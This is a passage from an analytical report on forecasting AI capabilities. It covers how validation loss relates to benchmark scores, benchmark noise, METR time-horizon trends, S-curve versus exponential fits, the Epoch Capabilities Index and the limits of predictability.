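Here L is the loss on a validation corpus, which is text kept out of training. A line relating task performance to L would be easy to extrapolate. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) tested how often this works by re-examining 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. They found that only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, closely fitted a line, and sorted the other 28 into five groups: inverse scaling, other changes of direction, noisy improvement, no visible trend, and "breakthrough" tasks with an S-shaped curve.

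The 39 per cent figure is the share of tasks whose curves closely fit a straight line, not the share that could be forecast by any method. Lourie and colleagues sorted the curves by shape and gave no numerical cutoff for a close fit. They counted S-shaped curves as failures, though the link used by Bhagia and colleagues could fit some of them if the data reached the steep part. The result still shows that a forecaster should check the shape of the link for each task before using it.

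The choice of validation corpus can also change which training data look better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web text, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. Both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared to score much higher at a given loss when it was measured on program code. Changing the validation corpus reversed which group looked better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation.

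Each comparison used the same models and scores, and only the horizontal axis changed. A likely explanation is that RedPajama contains much more code. Training on it lowers the loss on code without helping as much on HellaSwag, which shifts the models trained on RedPajama along the axis.

Lourie and colleagues then compared results on ten tasks from Gadre and colleagues' data with results on the same tasks from a separate set of models, using loss on C4 for both. Performance on CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in one set and changed direction in the other, where the test had fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second set because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The two sets also differed in model design and prompts, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. Even so, a relationship between loss and task performance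 fitted in one laboratory may not hold in another that uses the same test.

### Probability on the wrong answers

Multiple-choice scoring weakens the link for another reason, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They follow the calculation of a score step by step:

1. Take the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written.
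2. Divide it by the total probability of the listed options.
3. Give credit if the correct option has the largest share.

Scaling curves for loss predict only the probability that a model assigns to the right answer. That answer's share of the probability assigned to all the options, and whether the model answers correctly, also depend on the wrong options. Suppose a larger model doubles the probability of the right answer from 0.02 to 0.04, while the probability of the only wrong option rises from 0.01 to 0.06. The loss on the right answer improves, but the right answer's share falls from 67 to 40 per cent and the model now gets the question wrong.

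Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely each question's result followed training compute across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options reduced the share to 40 per cent. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The Brier score did not restore them, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

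These correlations are for single questions, many of which give erratic results. Averaging over thousands of questions removes much of this irregularity, which is why Bhagia and colleagues could predict the MMLU average to within a point.

One remedy is to forecast a loss that includes the wrong options. Bhagia and colleagues found that this loss predicted scores better when its true value was known, but the predictions were too sensitive to errors in forecasting the loss. On PIQA, a two-option test of practical reasoning, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to a score of 83 per cent. A 0.6 per cent error in the loss forecast for the 13-billion-parameter model contributed to a 2.9 per cent error in the score. On MMLU, using the new loss raised the same model's score error from under 1 per cent to 20.2 per cent. A measure closer to the score makes the score easier to predict, but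 forecasting that measure may require more precision than a scaling curve can give.

### Equal loss and similar ability

Loss predicts ability much better when the training data stay the same. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints of models that differed in data, size, tokenizer, training settings and architecture. They plotted each model's loss on ordinary text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the training data moved models onto a different curve, while most other changes had little effect, even switching from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which processes text through a running internal state instead of attention.

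The table compares four of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages.

| Training data | Design | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |

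The two Llama models have the same loss on ordinary text, but their losses on test answers differ by 0.74. Models trained on the same data differ by at most 0.16, though even a small difference in loss could matter on a test where performance changes steeply with loss.

This finding is compatible with the 39 per cent result because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the answers, which can change smoothly while the score does not. Their Mamba model never beat guessing on ARC-Challenge, yet its loss on the answers followed the fitted curve as closely as it did on other tests. Du and colleagues found a similar correspondence for scores. In their results, described in the previous section, models of three sizes began to beat guessing at about the same training loss.

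In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues use this correspondence to compare designs without forecasting any score. Suppose design A has a loss of 2.0 + 1.0x^(−0.30) at compute x, and design B has a loss of 2.0 + 1.1x^(−0.30). B needs 37 per cent more compute than A to reach any given loss. If the score depends only on loss, B also needs 37 per cent more compute to reach any given score, regardless of how loss maps to score.

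The comparison doesn't show when the ability will appear. If it appears at a loss of 2.2, A needs x = 214 and B needs x = 294. If it appears at 2.1, A needs about 2,150 and B about 2,960. If it appears only at 1.9, neither design ever acquires it. Models with losses above 2.2 would score at chance in all three cases, so the developer could not use their scores to determine which case is true. Design A is the better choice in the first two cases, but the second requires about ten times as much compute as the first.

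Lourie and colleagues compared accuracy with loss for their two transformer designs, pre-norm and post-norm. On several simple tests, including ARC-Easy, both designs followed the same trend. They warn that the argument for expecting a shared trend fails when the training data change, so a developer choosing between datasets can't rely on it.

### Signal and noise in benchmarks

To choose between datasets, developers often train a small model on each and compare test scores directly. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied which benchmarks make this comparison reliable. They define signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by their average. If small models score between 30 and 36 per cent, with an average of 33 and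 a standard deviation of 0.5 points between checkpoints, the ratio of signal to noise is 12. If they score between 50 and 51 per cent with the same standard deviation, the ratio is 2.

Noise can reverse a comparison between two models. If their true scores differ by 1 point and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the worse model scores higher about 8 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this happens about 32 per cent of the time.

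Heineman and colleagues compared models trained on 25 datasets. For each benchmark, they counted how often the ranking of two small models matched the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same two datasets. The rankings matched more often on benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal (the spread between models' scores) to noise (the variation in one model's score between checkpoints late in training), with a correlation of 0.79. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted the matches well. HellaSwag has little noise, but small models' scores on it are close together. ARC-Challenge separates models better, but one model's score on it varied by 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints.

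For forecasts of a single large model, low noise matters more than a wide spread between models. Heineman and colleagues applied the two-step method to a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.65 between noise and forecast error, so noise accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in error. Bhagia and colleagues had reported a stronger correlation, 0.82, between noise in task loss and the error of the second step for the 7-billion-parameter model. That figure covers ten tests, and without WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, it falls to 0.33.

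Developers can reduce noise by averaging a model's last checkpoints, which consistently improved predictions in Heineman and colleagues' tests. Removing noisy subtasks from a benchmark also helped, even when fewer than half the questions remained. These methods make it easier to measure a trend that small models already show, but they don't help predict an ability that small models lack. When every small model guesses on a large test, the scores can have very little noise and still not indicate whether a larger model will learn to answer it.

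## Extrapolating capability trends over calendar time

Many public forecasts of AI start from a chart that plots the best result so far against model release dates. The forecasts in the previous section start from a planned training run, whose size and data the developer knows. The slope of a chart based on release dates reflects the combined effect of spending, chips, algorithms and data.

A steady trend over time can't show how much each cause contributed. Suppose training compute doubles twice a year, algorithmic efficiency doubles once a year, and some capability doubles three times a year. If each doubling of compute adds *a* doublings of capability and each doubling of efficiency adds *b*, the trend shows only that 2*a* + *b* = 3. The pairs (1.5, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 2) all fit. If compute growth then slows to one doubling a year, these pairs predict that the capability will grow by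 a factor of 2.8, 4 and 5.7 a year, respectively. Training every model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters also makes their effects impossible to separate, but a developer can fix that by training new models at other ratios, while nobody can rerun the last seven years with a different mix of causes.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known trend of this kind, which tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when AI agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. The tasks come mainly from software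 engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check the results.

METR runs each model several times on every task and fits a logistic curve to its success rate:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter than h. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, it is 71 minutes.

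METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the estimate with 228 tasks instead of 170. The last column of the table shows how much the horizon would grow in two years at each new rate, calculated as 2^(730/D) for a doubling time of D days.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth over two years at the new rate |
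|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 13-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 48-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 300-fold |

The best model in the January table, Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Two years later, the three rates would give horizons of about 70, 255 and 1,600 hours, or roughly two, six and forty working weeks. A longer window has more data, while a shorter one is closer to how developers build models now, and we can't tell from the chart which matters more. Even for the window since 2023 alone, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which means growth of between 23-fold and 113-fold over two years.

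The trend since 2019 also combines two sets of measurements. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it used their old values. Among the models it reran, the new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. Largely as a result, the two-year projection from the trend since 2023 rose from 21-fold to 48-fold, although the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

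### Measurements near the edge of the test

In March 2026, METR (2026) examined how much its time-horizon estimates depend on choices in the analysis. It had just corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, a penalty that made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR then tried other reasonable analysis choices on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

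| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

The horizon in the second row is shorter despite the better record because of how the logistic curve is fitted. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to constrain the curve for long tasks, and the shallower curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length.

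Opus 4.6's horizon is lower on private tasks almost entirely because it did very well on a few public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. A handful of tasks can therefore change a model's horizon by 40 per cent.

Task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 per cent of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. Of the 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more, only 5 have measured human times. Some tasks are listed among the longest because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR calculated the correction in the table by extrapolation. It added increasing amounts of error to the task lengths, recorded how the horizon changed,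 and extended the trend back to zero error. It could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent.

For a long forecast, these errors matter less than the choice of window. A 40 per cent reduction in a horizon removes 0.74 doublings, which is 65 days of progress at METR's fastest rate and 145 days at its slowest. If the reduction applied equally to all models, it would not change the doubling time. The actual corrections are larger for the newest models, so they would also lengthen the doubling time, but not enough to explain the gap between 13-fold and 300-fold growth.

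By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an estimate of at least 16 hours, and warned that it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a harder set of tasks, including some that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

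These figures allow a rough test of the January rates. Applied to Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, the three rates would have given about 14, 24 and 49 hours by early September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. Astra's reported horizon of a working week, or 40 hours, lies between the two faster projections, so a projection based on the full record since 2019 would have been too low. The test is rough because the tasks changed and the reported horizon is a rounded, second-hand figure.

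The update also included evidence of weaknesses that a single trend hides. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are easier to train on tasks where a program can check the answer, so exponential growth on those tasks may not carry over to work that depends on judgment.

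Naam's broader objection, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work than the charts suggest, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports the claim that horizons are shorter, but not that the gap is growing. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of its researchers' tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

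Passing METR's logistic curve through these figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October horizon is only about one-eighteenth of a working week, but it grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. On this estimate, which comes from neither source, the gap is very large in level and moderate in growth rate. The estimate relies on only two data points for each month. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI also warns that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

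### Exponential growth or an S-curve

A trend that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. The paper uses the time horizons of 15 record-setting models on METR's original tasks, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

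Their simplest model is a logistic curve of horizon against release date. The best fit has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, before the newest models in the data were released. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. The record-setting models on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the implied ceiling is about 200 minutes.

The S-curve fits the horizons with a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because they fitted their curve to minimize errors in minutes, while METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measured in minutes, a 20 per cent error on GPT-5 is 28 minutes, while predicting zero for GPT-4 would be an error of only 5.4 minutes. Roughly reconstructing the S-curve from its ceiling,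 its inflection date and the 56-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 5 seconds, compared with the measured 5.4 minutes. The S-curve therefore fits most of the data badly, except for the last year.

Their second model separates two sources of progress:

h = γ₁ b(d) × [1 + γ₂ r(d)]

Here d is the release date, b is the ability of the base model, and r is the contribution of reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers. r is zero for models without this training, and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants. When both b and r are S-curves, the inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

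Ge and colleagues argue that when technologies multiply each other's effects, progress can look exponential for a long time, because a new technology takes over as an old one levels off. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps rising until the last inflection point and then flattens. In that product, the growth rate falls each time a component levels off, whereas METR's doubling times have become shorter. Their fitted model can produce an acceleration because it adds reasoning as a new component partway through. The forecast of a plateau therefore depends on the assumption that no comparable component will follow, and they say this can't be determined from the data alone.

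METR gives two reasons for not using a logistic curve. It has seen no slowdown, and small differences in early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason is stronger because, as the section on inflection points explained, early data barely constrain an S-curve's ceiling.

Later measurements rule out the ceiling of about 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 had already scored 289 minutes on the original tasks, though with an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and even the lowest estimate in the table above, 5 hours 20 minutes, is well over the ceiling.

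The two-part model needs a separate check because it allowed growth to continue into mid-2026. METR's long-run exponential, extended from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, gives 6.4 hours for early July, and the two-part model gives a similar value. After the two-part model's June inflection point, its reasoning term can at most double, so the model should plateau at roughly 12 hours, or slightly more if base models are still improving. The reported working week is about three times that plateau and about five times what METR's exponential gives for Astra's release date, so both projections were too low.

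These measurements are evidence against the particular curves that Ge and colleagues fitted, but they cannot rule out a later plateau. A new S-curve fitted to the longer record could have a later inflection point and a higher ceiling. A future plateau on METR's chart would also be ambiguous, since the horizon could appear to stall because the tasks had again become too easy.

### A break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

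Trends can also speed up, and people may not recognize the change until long afterwards. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organization Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. This places models that were never tested on the same benchmarks on one scale. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, reports that the best score on the index grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The later rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8.

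Epoch found the break by fitting two straight lines that meet at a date chosen by the fit. Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, and a search over many dates will sometimes find an apparent bend in a straight trend. A strict test has to allow for the search, for example by simulating straight trends with similar scatter and counting how often the best bend is as large as the one Epoch found. The size of the acceleration also depends on how the index is scaled. A 90 per cent increase in slope means that ability improved 90 per cent faster only if a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the index as at the bottom.

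The best evidence for the break is that the faster rate continued in data that Epoch had not used to identify the break. The record score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about 16 points a year. The Russian report gives similar rates of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch, and 16.4 since August 2025, according to OpenAI's internal version of the index. These rates cover different periods and models, so the higher one is not evidence of another acceleration.

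A forecast that extended the old rate from April 2024 would have been about 17 points too low by September 2026, an error as large as the whole gain from GPT-5 to Astra. But six months after the break, the old and new trends differed by only about 3.5 points, which one unusually strong release could have explained. Forecasters can confirm a break more easily if they wait longer, but by then their old forecasts will already be wrong.

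The trend may have broken a second time since then. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. The estimate on Anthropic's own benchmark index was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that share very uncertain.

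This break is much harder for outsiders to check. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR also notes that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. A forecaster with only public data and an Anthropic employee could therefore extend different trends from the same date, and each trend would fit the data that person had.

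### Forecast errors from other technologies

One way to estimate the error range of a trend forecast is to measure how far off forecasts from similar trends would have been in the past. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) did this for 53 technologies. They forecast each technology's cost from the data up to a given year, then compared the forecasts with the costs that followed.

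Their simplest model assumes that the logarithm of cost changes by the same average amount in every period, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster estimates the average from m past periods and extends it over t future ones. Two errors then add up:

1. The future shocks accumulate. Each has variance K², so together they contribute K²t.
2. The estimated average is wrong by an amount with variance K²/m. The forecast repeats this error in every period, which multiplies its size by t and its variance by t², giving K²t²/m.

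The total variance is

K² (t + t²/m)

The two parts are equal when t = m. When the forecast horizon is longer than the record (t > m), most of the error comes from not knowing the average rate.

Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the technology's volatility and by the factor for how far ahead the forecast was made. The scaled errors from very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution, so a forecaster with a short record for one technology can also use the records of others. Shocks in neighbouring years were correlated, which makes real errors larger than the simple formula gives, so they added a correction.

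The simple formula applies to METR's trends if growth is measured in doublings and time in half-year periods. The table assumes an illustrative shock of 0.5 doublings per period. For the window since 2019, m is 14, and a two-year forecast has t = 4, so the standard deviation is 0.5 × √(4 + 16/14), or 1.13 doublings.

| Models since | m | Standard deviation | Expected growth | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
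| 2019 | 14 | 1.13 doublings | 13-fold | 5 to 36 |
| 2023 | 6 | 1.29 doublings | 48-fold | 15 to 151 |
| 2024 | 4 | 1.41 doublings | 300-fold | 86 to 1,060 |

The first and last intervals do not overlap, although the periods of data used to estimate them do. If the average rate had stayed constant, the average over the last four half-years would typically differ from the average over all fourteen by only about 0.2 doublings per half-year. METR's rates for the two windows differ by 1.1. The comparison is approximate because METR's rates are slopes of fitted lines, not simple averages. Still, either the underlying rate changed or the shocks are much larger than 0.5 doublings. If the shocks were about 1.3 doublings, the difference would be unremarkable, but the 80 per cent interval from the longest record would then run from a slight decline to almost 200-fold growth.

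AI trends fit the other assumptions poorly as well. The cost of solar panels is measured in money per unit of power in every decade, while METR has twice changed the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. The formula also treats every shock as permanent, but part of the scatter in time horizons is measurement error, which doesn't accumulate. Unlike the 53 technologies, AI may be used to design its own successors. If this speeds up AI research, the average rate of improvement will change with progress. Decisions to spend more or to slow down can change it too.

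The method still gives a useful minimum width for forecast intervals. If an AI forecast is based on a short record and its interval is narrower than the formula gives, the forecaster needs some reason to expect AI progress to be steadier than progress in other technologies.

### How earlier AI forecasts fared

Time horizons have grown faster than METR's original trend implied. In January 2026, one of the study's main authors wrote that they had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the study appeared (METR, 2026). A doubling time of seven months would have given a factor of 2.4. The same author warned that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

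Other forecasts from the same period overestimated the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably strong arguments that models might reach a 50 per cent horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress in 2025 had been faster than the historical rate, but not by much, and estimated that the horizon doubled around every 135 days in 2025 and every 185 days in 2024. Five months later, with new models and new tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 88.6 days for the whole period since 2024.

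*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, used a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes, and a reader replied that the scenario's curve reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80 per cent horizon of only about 70 minutes. Another reader noted that models in the scenario solved 85 per cent of a set of real software problems by the end of August 2025, while the best actual result was about 75 per cent.

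The same forecaster can overestimate in one case and underestimate in another. According to Zvi, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration either. METR later estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic, although the low end of its range, 1.3, matches the high end of Greenblatt's.

Experts have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, its panel's median forecast for the arrival date was 2050, but nobody can score that forecast yet.

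Long-range forecasts have also changed greatly without being tested. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by its human researchers, describes two surveys taken a year apart. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. That is still 69 years after the first date, although a machine that could do every task could in principle do every job. Rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

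Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure how reliable its forecasters are. The cases above can't fill that gap because they cover about two years and several concern the same models on the same chart, so one surprising release can make many of the forecasts wrong at once. Farmer and Lafond could compare thousands of forecasts because costs had been recorded for decades in comparable units. A similar error law for AI would need many forecasts with dates and stated probabilities, on tests that stay difficult until the forecasts can be scored.

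## Which uncertainty cannot be removed

A long record of scored forecasts would show how often forecasters are wrong, but not whether they could have done better. Uncertainty is irreducible if it remains however well a forecaster uses the information they have. A claim that uncertainty is irreducible therefore has to specify that information, because it differs from person to person. For example, when a developer has finished a training run but not published its loss, only outsiders are uncertain about the loss.

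Irreducible loss, the floor of a loss curve, is different from the uncertainty that a forecaster cannot remove. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero et al.) gives irreducible entropy and Bayes error (the error rate of the best possible predictor) as examples of what sets the floor. For a language model, the floor reflects uncertainty about the next token given the text before it, whereas a forecaster's uncertainty is about the result of a training run given what the forecaster knows. If the loss follows a known power law with a floor of exactly 2.0, a forecaster can predict the average loss of a very large run almost perfectly, even though the model will still be unable to predict most tokens with certainty.

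The sources of uncertainty in a scaling forecast differ in what would reduce them.

| Source of uncertainty | What would reduce it |
|---|---|
| Average result at the scales tested | More seeds |
| Small models' losses above the best they could reach | Better tuning |
| The floor, the final slope and any break close to the data | Larger runs |
| When an ability with a known precursor will appear | Additional measurements inside the model |
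| Which result a single run will have when outcomes split by seed | Nothing available before the run |
| A decision that nobody has made yet | Nothing that settles it before the decision |

### Two hard cases

If a sharp break lies at ten times the scale of the largest run, more seeds and better tuning won't reveal it, because it has almost no effect on the existing runs. A larger run could reveal it, but if scale is measured in compute, detecting the sharpest break in the earlier example would take a run with about three-quarters of the compute needed to reach the break. An internal measurement might give a warning with less compute if someone knew what to track. An outsider with neither the compute nor access to the model cannot reduce this uncertainty.

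Suppose that half of all runs at some scale succeed at a task and half fail, depending on the seed. Training with more seeds would give a better estimate of the success rate, but the next run would still be equally likely to succeed or fail. Measurements during training could reveal the outcome before the run ends, but only after the developer has committed to it.

The developer chooses the random seed before training, and on identical software and hardware the seed, settings and data largely determine the result. A forecaster could in principle have this information in advance, but nobody knows a general way to work out the result without doing the training.

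A developer can also improve the odds of getting a successful model without predicting which run will succeed. If each run has a 50 per cent chance of success, training with three different seeds and keeping the best result raises the chance of at least one success to 87.5 per cent. This takes three times the compute, and the outcome of each run remains as uncertain as before.

### Whether more predictors always help

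Caballero and colleagues argue that the accuracy and confidence of scaling predictions "can only increase (or remain the same)" as researchers include more relevant predictors. They base this on an inequality from information theory,

H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y)

where Y is the result and X stands for predictors such as model size, data and learning rate. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals zero when the outcome is certain and one bit for a fair coin toss. H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains after learning X, averaged over the possible values of X. To reduce it as far as possible, they say, researchers would have to identify everything causally related to the result and build a complete model of how the result depends on it.

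Extra information provably never increases entropy on average, but a particular observation can. Suppose 90 per cent of runs succeed, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. A warning sign appears in 20 per cent of runs, half of which fail, and every run without the sign succeeds. Knowing whether the sign appeared reduces the entropy to 0.2 bits on average. But a developer who sees the sign faces one bit of uncertainty, more than before, and is right to be less confident about the outcome.

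The theorem also assumes that the forecaster knows the joint distribution of X and Y. In practice researchers estimate it from runs, and every extra predictor adds a constant to estimate. For a linear relation with p independent, normally distributed predictors of known mean, fitted by least squares to n runs, the expected squared error on a new run is

σ²(n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

Here σ² is the variance that would remain if the researcher knew all the constants. In the following example, adding four predictors lowers σ² from 1.0 to 0.8.

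| Predictors | Variance with known constants | Expected squared error, 10 runs | Expected squared error, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.80 | 0.84 |

With 100 runs the four extra predictors help. With 10, they make the forecast much worse, although all of them are relevant.

Extra flexibility can also make predictions worse when the predictors stay the same. Caballero and colleagues compared a simplified but still very flexible version of UNSL with a formula of the Chinchilla type. On the average error rate of recurrent networks across eight common-sense tests, the flexible version had an RMSLE of 0.265, compared with 0.052 for the simpler formula. Flexibility may not be the only cause, since the flexible version also has no separate floor. It did better than the simpler formula on five of the eight language tasks in that comparison.

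Their own fitting procedure guards against this problem by penalizing large exponents and, as with BNSL, using held-out runs to choose the number of breaks. These precautions are necessary because a richer model can predict worse. The inequality is a good reason to look for relevant predictors, but it doesn't guarantee that adding them will improve a fitted formula.

A predictor must also be available when the forecast is made. A model's final training loss may predict its test scores well, but nobody knows the loss before training. The relation between the predictor and the outcome must stay the same beyond the range of the data, and in a new regime it does not.

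### Three kinds of unpredictability

Economists have studied forecasts that fail because a relation changes. Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, define three kinds of unpredictability:

- A quantity ε is intrinsically unpredictable, relative to information I, if knowing I does not change its distribution: D(ε|I) = D(ε).
- Instance unpredictability means that there is a non-negligible chance of an extreme value whose timing and size nobody can know in advance, even if its probability is known.
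- Extrinsic unpredictability means that the distribution itself shifts in a way that the available information does not reveal: Dₜ₊₁(ε) ≠ Dₜ(ε) for some time t.

An Oxford Martin School article co-written by Hendry uses dice to illustrate different kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can predict the next roll of a fair die, but anyone can calculate that three sixes in a row come up once in 216 attempts on average. The chance of ten sixes in a row is about one in 60 million. If enough people play, it will happen to someone, but no one can predict when. If a cheat switches on a hidden magnet, the calculated odds no longer apply, and the other players may take a long time to notice.

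In a scaling forecast, ordinary variation between random seeds is intrinsically unpredictable before the run. A rare run that learns a skill most runs miss is an example of instance unpredictability. An unforeseen break in the trend beyond the observed scales is extrinsically unpredictable, like a break in an economic forecast, except that it occurs at a larger scale rather than a later time. The comparison with economics is limited because a developer can repeat a run at an earlier scale, which economists cannot do with last year's economy.

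Hendry and Mizon prove that forecasts using only part of the relevant information are less accurate but still right on average, as long as the distribution stays the same. After a shift, forecasts based on the old distribution can be wrong on average too. If a break raises the average loss at some scale from 2.10 to 2.25, forecasts from the old curve will be 0.15 too low on average, however many runs were used to fit it.

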